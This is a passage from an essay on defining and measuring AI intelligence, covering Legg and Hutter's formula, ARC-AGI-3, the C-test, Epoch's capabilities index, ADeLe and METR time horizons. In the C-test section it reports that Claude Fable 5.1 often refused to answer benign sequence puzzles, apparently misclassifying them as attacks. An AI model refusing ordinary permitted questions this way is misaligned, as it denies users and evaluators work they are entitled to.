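Proving that a program is the shortest one describing an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Finding a program therefore shows only that the environment's complexity is at most that program's length. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

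An evaluator can still put limits on the score, because the weights never add up to more than 1. Suppose the evaluator has tested only the three environments in the table, out of infinitely many. Their weights add up to about 0.39, which leaves at most 0.61 for all the others. The learner's universal intelligence is then between 0.325 and 0.934, and the chess program's is between 0.066 and 0.675, so either could have the higher score. Testing more environments narrows these ranges, but they never shrink to a single number, because the weights add up to less than 1 by an amount that nobody can calculate.

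Legg and Hutter accept this because they set out to write a definition, not a test. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, roughly a sequence with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random, but defining "random" as "passes these checks" would be worse, since someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. This is a good argument for keeping a definition separate from the tests for it, even if nobody can calculate what it defines.

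### How the reference machine changes the score

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. On a different reference machine with the rules of chess built in, chess might take 1 bit and the other two environments 3 and 4 bits. The learner's total would then fall to about 0.16 and the chess program's would rise to about 0.53, although both agents behave as before.

Mathematicians often treat the choice of machine as harmless, because switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That number is negligible for long strings. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses complexity as an exponent, so taking 5 bits off the complexity of chess multiplies its weight by 32.

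In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that the effect has almost no limit for a slightly modified version of the formula. They construct an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. They then give this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. Every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

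Similar constructions can make any agent that a computer could run, including one that does nothing, score almost as high as the best possible agent. They can also make AIXI, a theoretical agent, score almost zero. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the weights are based on its own reference machine, but not necessarily when they are based on a different one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the theory defines intelligence only relative to a machine.

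Evaluators could try to exclude contrived machines like these by accepting only machines with short translation programs to and from a standard one, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines from how easily each can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could reorder agents, although they expected little change among highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. The 2015 proofs don't refute that expectation, because they only show what can happen with a badly chosen machine.

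### A test built from the definition

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). A computer generates random programs, uses each as an environment and averages the agent's rewards. Each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn, so simple environments come up more often without anyone having to calculate their complexity. The reference machine runs BF, an eight-symbol programming language to which they added an instruction for producing random symbols.

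AIQ differs from the formula in several ways. It discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps to respond and stops each trial after a fixed number of turns. It also counts every program that describes an environment toward that environment's weight, not only the shortest. Rewards run from −100 to 100, and half the environments reverse them, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

In trials of 100,000 turns, six agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that tracked only the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning by trial and error), and an approximation of AIXI. The AIXI approximation did comparatively worse in shorter trials because it learns slowly, so trial length can also affect the ranking. Small changes to the machine, such as using more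 symbols, made little difference to the results. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since all the machines were variants of BF, and Legg and Veness call it one data point.

The formula and AIQ both average an agent's rewards, so the difference between them is meaningful after rescaling. Part of that difference comes from sampling a limited number of programs, usually 10,000, and the error bars cover that part. The time limit and the other simplifications also shift the result by a definite amount, but nobody can calculate it.

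In a related test with simpler environments, people did no better than a basic Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. Legg and Hutter had also wondered whether people would score well on universal intelligence, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing the human senses. If people scored no higher than a simple algorithm on the exact formula, most readers would probably doubt the formula before they doubted human intelligence, because they would be comparing it with an idea of intelligence they already had.

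### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and that for now the only range researchers can sensibly use is the one that matters to people. It rejects a single scale for all possible minds. Even human intelligence is specialized, since people find their way easily in two dimensions, struggle in three and fail in four.

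The other main objection is to measuring skill. A developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The system's *priors* are what it knows at the start, and its *experience* is the practice it gets. If two systems have the same priors and experience, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at tasks it could not have known in advance. The definition also accounts for *generalization difficulty*, roughly how far the new situations differ from those the system has practiced on.

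In the formal version, a system trains on examples of a task and produces a "skill program", which is then tested on new situations. For a game-playing AI, the skill program is the finished network, and the intelligent system is the algorithm that trained it. The formal measure uses the mathematics of program length, as Legg and Hutter's does, so it can't be calculated exactly either.

The same system can rate very high under one definition and very low under the other. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well on universal intelligence with a stored table of what AIXI would do in the first turns, provided that later rewards count for little. The table would score nearly as high as AIXI. By Chollet's definition it would have hardly any intelligence, because it starts with all its answers and learns nothing. Both definitions are precise, and making either more precise would not resolve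 this difference.

### What the ARC tasks measure

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to put the definition into practice. In the original version, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles use no language or cultural symbols and rely on knowledge of objects, goal-directed behavior, small numbers and simple geometry, which Chollet thinks people are born with. If every solver starts with that knowledge and sees the same few examples, their priors and experience are equal, and differences in success should reflect differences in efficiency.

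Language models trained on a large share of the internet start with far more than that knowledge, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test. An ARC score doesn't subtract this advantage or include a calculation of generalization difficulty. It also omits computing costs, though testers may report them separately. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on ARC, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

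The current version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. It has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. It measures one kind of efficiency directly, by counting the actions a player takes to solve an unfamiliar environment. To set a human baseline, the testers recruited about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

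The best AI models' scores rose from almost zero to 100 percent in eight months. When ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark in March, people scored 100 percent and leading models 0.26 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent.

These models now learn the games with fewer actions than most people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, when run with the software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to continue to distinguish people from AI, so the result is strong evidence against a limit the test's own makers had predicted.

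Whether the models are more efficient than people depends on which resource is measured. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists data, time, computing power and risk, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to combine them into a count of actions. Testing GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the 55 semi-private environments cost $17,332, or about $315 each, while human participants received about $13 per game before bonuses. Most of the $13 paid for people's time. ARC Prize estimates the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

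The count also starts only when the game begins, so if a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the score would leave out that practice, which Chollet's definition would include as experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that a definition tied so closely to one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

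### A test measured in bits

In *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026), Hernández-Orallo objects that Chollet's theory plays no part in making the ARC tasks, because people design most of them by hand and set their difficulty by human performance. The paper's alternative, C-test ONE, calculates each question's difficulty from a formula. It updates the 1998 C-test, in which test-takers gave the next letter in series that tiny programs had generated.

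Each new question is a sequence to continue, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A language model invents the rules, and the procedure rejects a sequence if another rule of similar simplicity continues it differently. The original C-test rejected a, b, b, c, c for this reason. The next letter could be c, if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

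The difficulty comes from *Levin complexity*, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. Here the "program" is a hint in plain English, and a small language model is the reference machine:

difficulty = the lowest value of [cost of the hint + log₂(number of tokens used)].

The minimum is over all hints that lead the reference model to the correct continuation. A hint adds −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to its wording after reading the sequence, so a hint that the sequence already suggests adds few bits. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model processes. If a hint adds 20 bits and the model uses 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. Some sequences need no hint, so their difficulty depends only on the number of tokens.

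Levin complexity is computable in principle, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody can try every possible hint in practice. The procedure uses the best hint it finds, so the true difficulty may be lower than its estimate. It can still produce questions that are too hard for the model that helped to make them, because it starts from the rule and already has the answer.

The procedure generated 151 questions, and 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, the most successful of three reference models. Twelve language models then tried each question three times and had to get all five next terms right. Success fell as difficulty rose, with an overall rank correlation of −0.79. The table shows the difficulties at which the fitted success rates of four of the twelve models dropped to two-thirds and one-third.

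| Model | Two-thirds correct | One-third correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 bits | 171 bits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 bits | 105 bits |
| OLMo-2-7B | 8 bits | 10 bits |

Only ten questions are above 190 bits, so the results at the hard end of the scale rest on little data. Claude Fable 5.1's results are also partly those of a substitute model, which gave roughly two-fifths of its replies because Claude often refused to answer, perhaps because its safety filters misclassified the strange sequences as attacks. A much cruder measure of difficulty also predicted success almost as well as the theory did. The number of characters in the simplest description of the whole sequence had a correlation of −0.70 with success, so the theory improves the prediction only modestly. The theory's advantage was larger for the six strongest models on the harder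 half of the questions, where its measure had a correlation of −0.48 with success, compared with −0.31 for the length of the original rule.

The choice of reference model mattered far less than Leike and Hutter's proofs allow. The three reference models ranked the twelve test-takers in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. However, on 28 questions that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified, each model's difficulty ratings predicted its own successes better than the other model's ratings did. The two sets of ratings predicted the twelve test-takers' successes about equally well. All three reference models learned from human text, so the experiment doesn't show what a very different reference machine would do.

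### Does the C-test have meaningful ratios?

Hernández-Orallo describes the C-test as a ratio scale, so one model could have twice the ability of another. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it answers half the questions correctly. If the scale has a true zero, abilities calculated with different reference machines should differ only by a multiplying factor. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because changing the reference machine could also add a constant to every difficulty and so move the zero.

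The three sets of abilities were close to proportional. Those based on the weaker Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those based on Qwen3-14B, and those based on Phi-4-reasoning were about the same as Qwen3-14B's. The correlations between the sets were at least 0.985. When Hernández-Orallo fitted a straight line to each pair of sets, the lines' intercepts were at most 7 bits from zero, which could be chance. The fits depend partly on two very weak models with abilities near zero. Without them, the results are still compatible with a true zero but less certain. Hernández-Orallo presents this only as a check on whether a ratio scale is possible.

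The check supports ratios of bits, but saying that one model has "twice the ability" of another also requires choosing bits as the measure of ability. Bits are the logarithm of the length of a search for the answer. Measured in bits, a model at 160 has twice the ability of one at 80. If ability were the length of the search, the first model would have 2⁸⁰ times the ability of the second. The models' answers don't determine which of the two measures to call ability.

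### One gap with a definition and one without

A formula divides the distance between a test and the everyday idea of intelligence into two parts:

test − everyday idea = (test − formula) + (formula − everyday idea).

If the test is on the formula's scale, the first bracket is an ordinary difference. It has a value even when nobody can find it, as with AIQ, and researchers can sometimes narrow it down. In the C-test, for example, finding a simpler hint can only lower a question's estimated difficulty, so further searching brings the estimate closer to the defined value. ARC scores are not yet on the scale of Chollet's formula, so they would have to be converted before even this bracket could be calculated.

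The second bracket has the same problem as before, because the everyday idea of intelligence still has no numbers. Chollet acknowledges that many definitions may be valid and intends his to be useful for research. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to that alone.

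Researchers could close the second gap by agreeing to define "intelligence" by one of the formulas. Physicists did something similar with Kelvin's definition of temperature, but a well-tested theory supported that definition. The formulas for intelligence give different results, as the stored table of AIXI's moves shows. To choose between them, researchers would have to ask which result is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

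## Building a scale for capability

Evaluators have tried to build scales for AI capability much as instrument makers built scales for temperature, without first agreeing on a formula for intelligence. One approach infers a model's capability from its scores on dozens of benchmarks. Another rates what each question demands and ties the ratings to the share of people who could answer it. A third bases its scale on how long tasks take a skilled person.

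### Inferring ability from scores

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It treats ability as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes and that the tester infers from the pattern of answers. In a common version, the probability that someone with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

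1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

This S-shaped curve is called a *logistic* curve. The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and *a*, the question's slope, determines how sharply it rises from there. *θ* should be the same on any set of questions that fits the model, whereas a true score in classical test theory is specific to one test and would be lower on a harder one.

This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose every slope is 1. Model Y scores 73 percent on an easy test and 27 percent on a hard one, which puts Y one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's. The tests therefore differ in difficulty by two units. If model X scores 50 percent on the easy test and model Z scores 50 percent on the hard one, Z is two units ahead of X.

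The size of a unit is a convention. Choose any positive number *k* and any number *c*, and replace *θ* by *kθ* + *c*, *b* by *kb* + *c* and *a* by *a*/*k*. The exponent is the same as before, because

(*a*/*k*) × [(*kθ* + *c*) − (*kb* + *c*)] = *a*(*θ* − *b*).

For example, a model with ability 2 has a 73 percent chance on a question with difficulty 1 and slope 1. If *k* is 20 and *c* is 100, the ability becomes 140, the difficulty 120 and the slope 0.05, and the chance is still 73 percent. Both sets of numbers always give the same predictions, so no test result can support one over the other. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

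The spacing is also partly a convention, though this is easier to miss. Let *u* = e^*θ* and *v* = e^*b*, and use *u* and *v* as the measures of ability and difficulty. The probability of success is now

*u*ᵃ / (*u*ᵃ + *v*ᵃ),

which gives exactly the same predictions with a different curve. Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. The two steps between them used to be equal, and now the second is 2.7 times as large as the first. Any other increasing function would work too, as long as the curve changes to match. The equal steps therefore come from the decision to use a logistic curve, much as equal degrees on a mercury thermometer come from the assumption that mercury expands evenly.

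### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks and estimates the capabilities of about 200 models. Epoch AI maintains a public version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index treats each benchmark as a single question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as the logistic curve above, where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from a table of benchmark scores, without using information about a model's developer, release date or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because a score near 0 or 100 shows only that the model is well below or well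 above the benchmark's level.

Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. These two models fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water did for thermometers. One point on the index is one-twentieth of the estimated gap between them and has no other meaning. Ho and colleagues, using a different unit, estimated that the leading models improve by about 0.6 a year, which they compared to the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In a table Epoch AI compiled from data up to December 2025, those two models score 137 and 150, so the same improvement is about 13 points on the index.

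In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the lead at 169, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI's November 11 brief reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month.

### What five points mean

A five-point lead means something different on each benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of Chollet's grid puzzles, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

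| Model's place on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 145 to 150 adds 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. By the same formula, going from 169 to 174 adds only about 4 percentage points on WeirdML and less than 0.5 on ARC-AGI, because models at that level get nearly everything right. Anywhere on the scale, though, five points multiply the odds by the same factor, about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. The odds here are the expected score divided by the amount it falls short of 100 percent.

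Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equal spacing follows from the choice of curve and would be hard to justify in any other way. Additive conjoint measurement could show that capability is a quantity, but it requires the tests to have the same order of difficulty for every model. Benchmarks whose curves cross don't meet that requirement. In the table, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the model at 140 but easier for the model at 150.

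The spacing matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. But a scale with wider spacing at the lower end would show a smaller acceleration, or none, and would fit the benchmark scores just as well if the curve changed to match. Epoch AI also points to a similar acceleration in 2024 on a scale based on working time. This is useful support from a different measure, though that scale has its own spacing, which treats each doubling of time as an equal step.

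Small differences on the index may also be due to chance. In the December 2025 data, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (90 percent interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0). A two-point lead between two such models may not be real, though a five-point lead probably is. Scores can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them as new results arrive. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, respectively 3 and 2 points below their October scores.

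Even a real lead in the overall score doesn't show what a model is better at. Epoch AI also calculates the index for particular fields. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software engineering, despite its lower overall score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Because Epoch AI scales every field to the overall index, the scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

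Ho and colleagues call the assumption that one number can capture a model's capability "over-simplified". They defend the method on practical grounds because it takes few resources, uses existing results, and can compare models over many years even though most individual benchmarks are informative only briefly. Its ranking also matches their experience of using the models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialized model may score low despite being very good in its own field, and that developers who train for particular benchmarks can make their models look more capable than they are.

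### Rating what each question demands

The difficulties in Epoch AI's index come from the models' results, so they depend on which models are in the table. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which instead rates each question by what it requires, before any model has tried it.

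It has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The remaining two are for things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. One is *atypicality*, which is how unlikely a model is to have seen something similar before. The other is *volume*. Ten easy additions are harder than one if all ten answers must be right, but they involve the same mathematics.

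Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for each level. The same question can have different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might be level 4 for understanding minds but is level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

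Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the descriptions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which produced 289,944 ratings. They compared the model's ratings with those of people. They then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted how success fell as the demand rose and used the curve to estimate an ability. Each model therefore has a profile of 18 numbers that doesn't depend on how other models did.

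A profile of a model's abilities can explain why it fails a particular question. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics problems, doesn't help anyone predict which problems the model will get wrong.

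To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It used only the question's 18 demand levels and how easy the answer was to guess. It predicted better than programs that used the questions' text, including fine-tuned language models. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks left out of its training, where a program that had only learned the quirks of familiar tests would do badly.

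This is good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for language models. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures the ability it is named after, because a scale with the wrong name would predict just as well. Zhou and colleagues also say that atypicality, volume and guessability, none of which is an ability, account for an important part of the predictability.

Other results do support the scales' names. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, and models that reason at length before answering scored higher on logic and quantitative reasoning, which is roughly what one would expect if the scales measure what they are supposed to. The ratings also show that many existing benchmarks lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were meant to measure (under-coverage) and also required other abilities (contamination).

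### Using the world's population as the anchor

The written descriptions put questions in order on each scale, but they don't guarantee that level 3 for knowledge is as demanding as level 3 for spatial reasoning. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to give the levels a common meaning by using the share of all people in the world who would answer a question correctly. If that share is *p*, the question's level is

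*L* = −log_*B*(*p*).

With a base *B* of 10, a question is at level 0 if everyone in the world can answer it, level 1 if a tenth of people can, level 2 if one in 100 can, and level 5 if one in 100,000 can. Each level up means that a tenth as many people would succeed, whichever ability the question tests.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers started from the results of five existing tests. They used only questions that a person could answer from the text alone.

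| Test | Questions used | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 64 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS | 300 | Schoolchildren aged about 9 to 14 |
| ICAR | 25 | About 240,000 people, with an average age of about 25 |
| UK Biobank | 13 | 168,415 British adults, mostly aged 40 to 69 |
| ReliabilityBench | 401 | 189 residents of the United States and Britain |

They then asked language models to extrapolate from the students to the world's population. In one PISA question, students were given a formula that relates the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and had to work out how fast he was walking. Nineteen percent got it right. The model receives the question, the answer, the 19 percent figure and a description of the students. It must estimate what percentage of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, health and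 language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

The researchers had no way to check that estimate directly, so they tested the method on a smaller extrapolation. They gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as the women or the students from one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for using the group's own rate unadjusted. On PISA the models were off by 9 to 11 points.

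On TIMSS, which covers more varied material and more school systems, the five language models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points. The unadjusted rates were off by about 13, so three of the models made the estimates worse. Their estimates also correlated less with the true rates, at 0.53 to 0.71 compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same countries, but it gives little reason to trust the method across cultures.

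The results by country are even more worrying. For a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59. For another group, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02. According to the paper, this suggests that the method gets predictably worse as cultural distance increases, and better language models should improve it. But the scale is supposed to represent everyone, and most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best.

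The same error in the estimated share also changes the level more for hard questions. If the true share is 50 percent and the estimate is 53 percent, the level falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the true share is 1 percent and the estimate is 4 percent, it falls from 2 to 1.4. The human data contain little information about the hardest questions, because 189 people can't show whether one person in 100,000 would succeed. The upper levels, which matter most for leading AI models, therefore rest mainly on extrapolation.

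Despite these problems, the calibration showed a large inconsistency in ADeLe's original levels. The rule of thumb was that each level should be about ten times as rare as the one below, and the researchers estimated the actual ratio on each scale.

| Scale | How many times fewer people succeed at each higher level |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
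| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

Going up three levels reduces the share of people who succeed by a factor of about 33,000 for volume, but only halves it for spatial reasoning. Comparing a model's levels on the two scales before this correction would have been badly misleading. After the correction, current AI models come out further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. The factors are uncertain because each comes from a line through at most five averages of the language models' estimates. The line for understanding other people's minds sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels.

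### Measuring in working time

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures capability in familiar units of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. METR usually reports the time horizon at 50 percent reliability and also publishes one at 80 percent.

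The original tasks came from three collections of software and research work, and according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) they would take a person between one second and 16 hours. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure, METR had people do tasks to find out how long they take, ran each model about eight times on every task, and fitted a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is

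1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *s* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Suppose *s* is 1 and the horizon is one hour. The model then has an 80 percent chance on 15-minute tasks and a 20 percent chance on four-hour tasks.

The horizon is measured in minutes of a skilled person's work, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but it may not represent twice as much ability. The horizon doesn't measure the time the model takes, which may be much shorter. A model with a five-hour horizon fails about half of five-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on for them.

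*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later wrote that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Individual models' horizons are much less certain than the trend. The table shows some of METR's estimates, as Epoch AI recorded them in December 2025, and the same models' places on Epoch AI's index.

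| Model | Index | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 45 minutes to 2 hours 27 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146 | 39 minutes | 19 minutes to 1 hour 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |

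Newer models have overtaken all five, but the table shows how the uncertainty grows as models approach the limit of the test. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval is longer than the longest of the original tasks. It is also 11 times the bottom, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the seven-month rate. To locate a horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. When there are few tasks that it usually fails, the results put hardly any upper limit on the horizon.

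METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, but acknowledged that relatively few of them were too hard for the latest models, and said it was working to raise the level of capability it could measure. METR (2026) also acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, but thought this was worthwhile because the set was better overall. The intervals around its estimates don't cover that change, because they describe only the uncertainty about a model's horizon on a given kind of task.

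### How well the two scales agree

Epoch AI says that when it launched its index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The table suggests that a doubling takes about seven points. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its horizon is 7.4 times as long, which is almost three doublings.

For individual models the relationship is looser. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 tie on the index, but Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is twice as long. Claude Opus 4 is three points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index, but its horizon is more than double Gemini's. The intervals overlap in both cases, so chance may explain some of these differences. The scales could also disagree without either being wrong, because the index combines dozens of benchmarks from many fields and the time horizon is based on software tasks. METR has extended its method to areas such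 as self-driving and computer use because AI's capabilities vary so much between types of task. A time horizon therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

### Does the choice of anchor hide the gap?

A common objection is that each of these scales measures something narrower than intelligence, and that the gap between target and proxy has only moved into the choice of anchor. The first point is clearly right, since the scales measure benchmark performance, rarity among people and working time. Whether the anchor causes the gap depends on what would change if the builders replaced it.

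If Epoch AI's index used two other models in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, every score would change, but the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them would not. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, because a model can lead in mathematics and trail in software engineering, as GPT-6 Astra does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* responds to this concern with a plan to let users who disagree with the selection choose their own benchmarks. This would show users how much the selection matters, but they would still have to decide which benchmarks represent the capability they care about.

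The human anchors set the unit and also determine which questions or tasks count as difficult. The builders of the population scale deny that it is circular to use people to define a scale and then use that scale to compare AI with people. Someone could take the average length of a human foot as a unit, then use it to measure both particular people's feet and other objects.

This answers the objection of circularity, but the comparison with feet is imperfect. If a different population had longer feet, every length would change by the same factor. A different population might also find different questions hard, which would change the order of difficulty. On TIMSS, the order of difficulty in a single country had an average correlation of 0.79 with the order in the whole sample. That is high, but a change of unit would give a correlation of exactly 1.

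Working time has the same weakness. If METR's experts all took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double and comparisons between models would stay the same. But a less experienced group might take ten times as long as the experts on a security problem and no longer than them on a routine script. This could reverse which of the two tasks counts as longer, and the horizon of a model that was good at security would rise more than those of other models.

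The builders argue that human difficulty matters for machines because people and AI models tend to fail at the same things, provided difficulty is measured well. They cite experiments with additions and anagrams, and METR's finding that models' success rate falls steadily as tasks take people longer. This is a reasonable basis for a scale, but it holds only on average. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models could solve very hard college-level mathematics problems and still fail at some basic arithmetic. No single order of difficulty can fit both people and a model with this pattern.

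Still, the scales have produced claims that people can test, which arguments about the word "intelligence" have not. Anyone with enough software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours could check the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of them. Testing a few thousand more people in Indonesia or Egypt would likewise show how far off the estimates of rarity are, at least at the lower levels.

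People who use the scales usually want to know something more, such as whether a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

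## Evidence that a proxy tracks its target

Epoch AI could compare AI models' work with the standard it sets for its own employees. Evaluators of reasoning or intelligence usually have no such standard, and they can't calculate how far a score is from the target. But they can check whether the score rises and falls with other signs of the target, stays similar on a fresh test, and predicts success at real work, as it should if it reflects the target. Failing such a check is usually more informative than passing it, because a score can pass for the wrong reason.

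### What a score should correlate with

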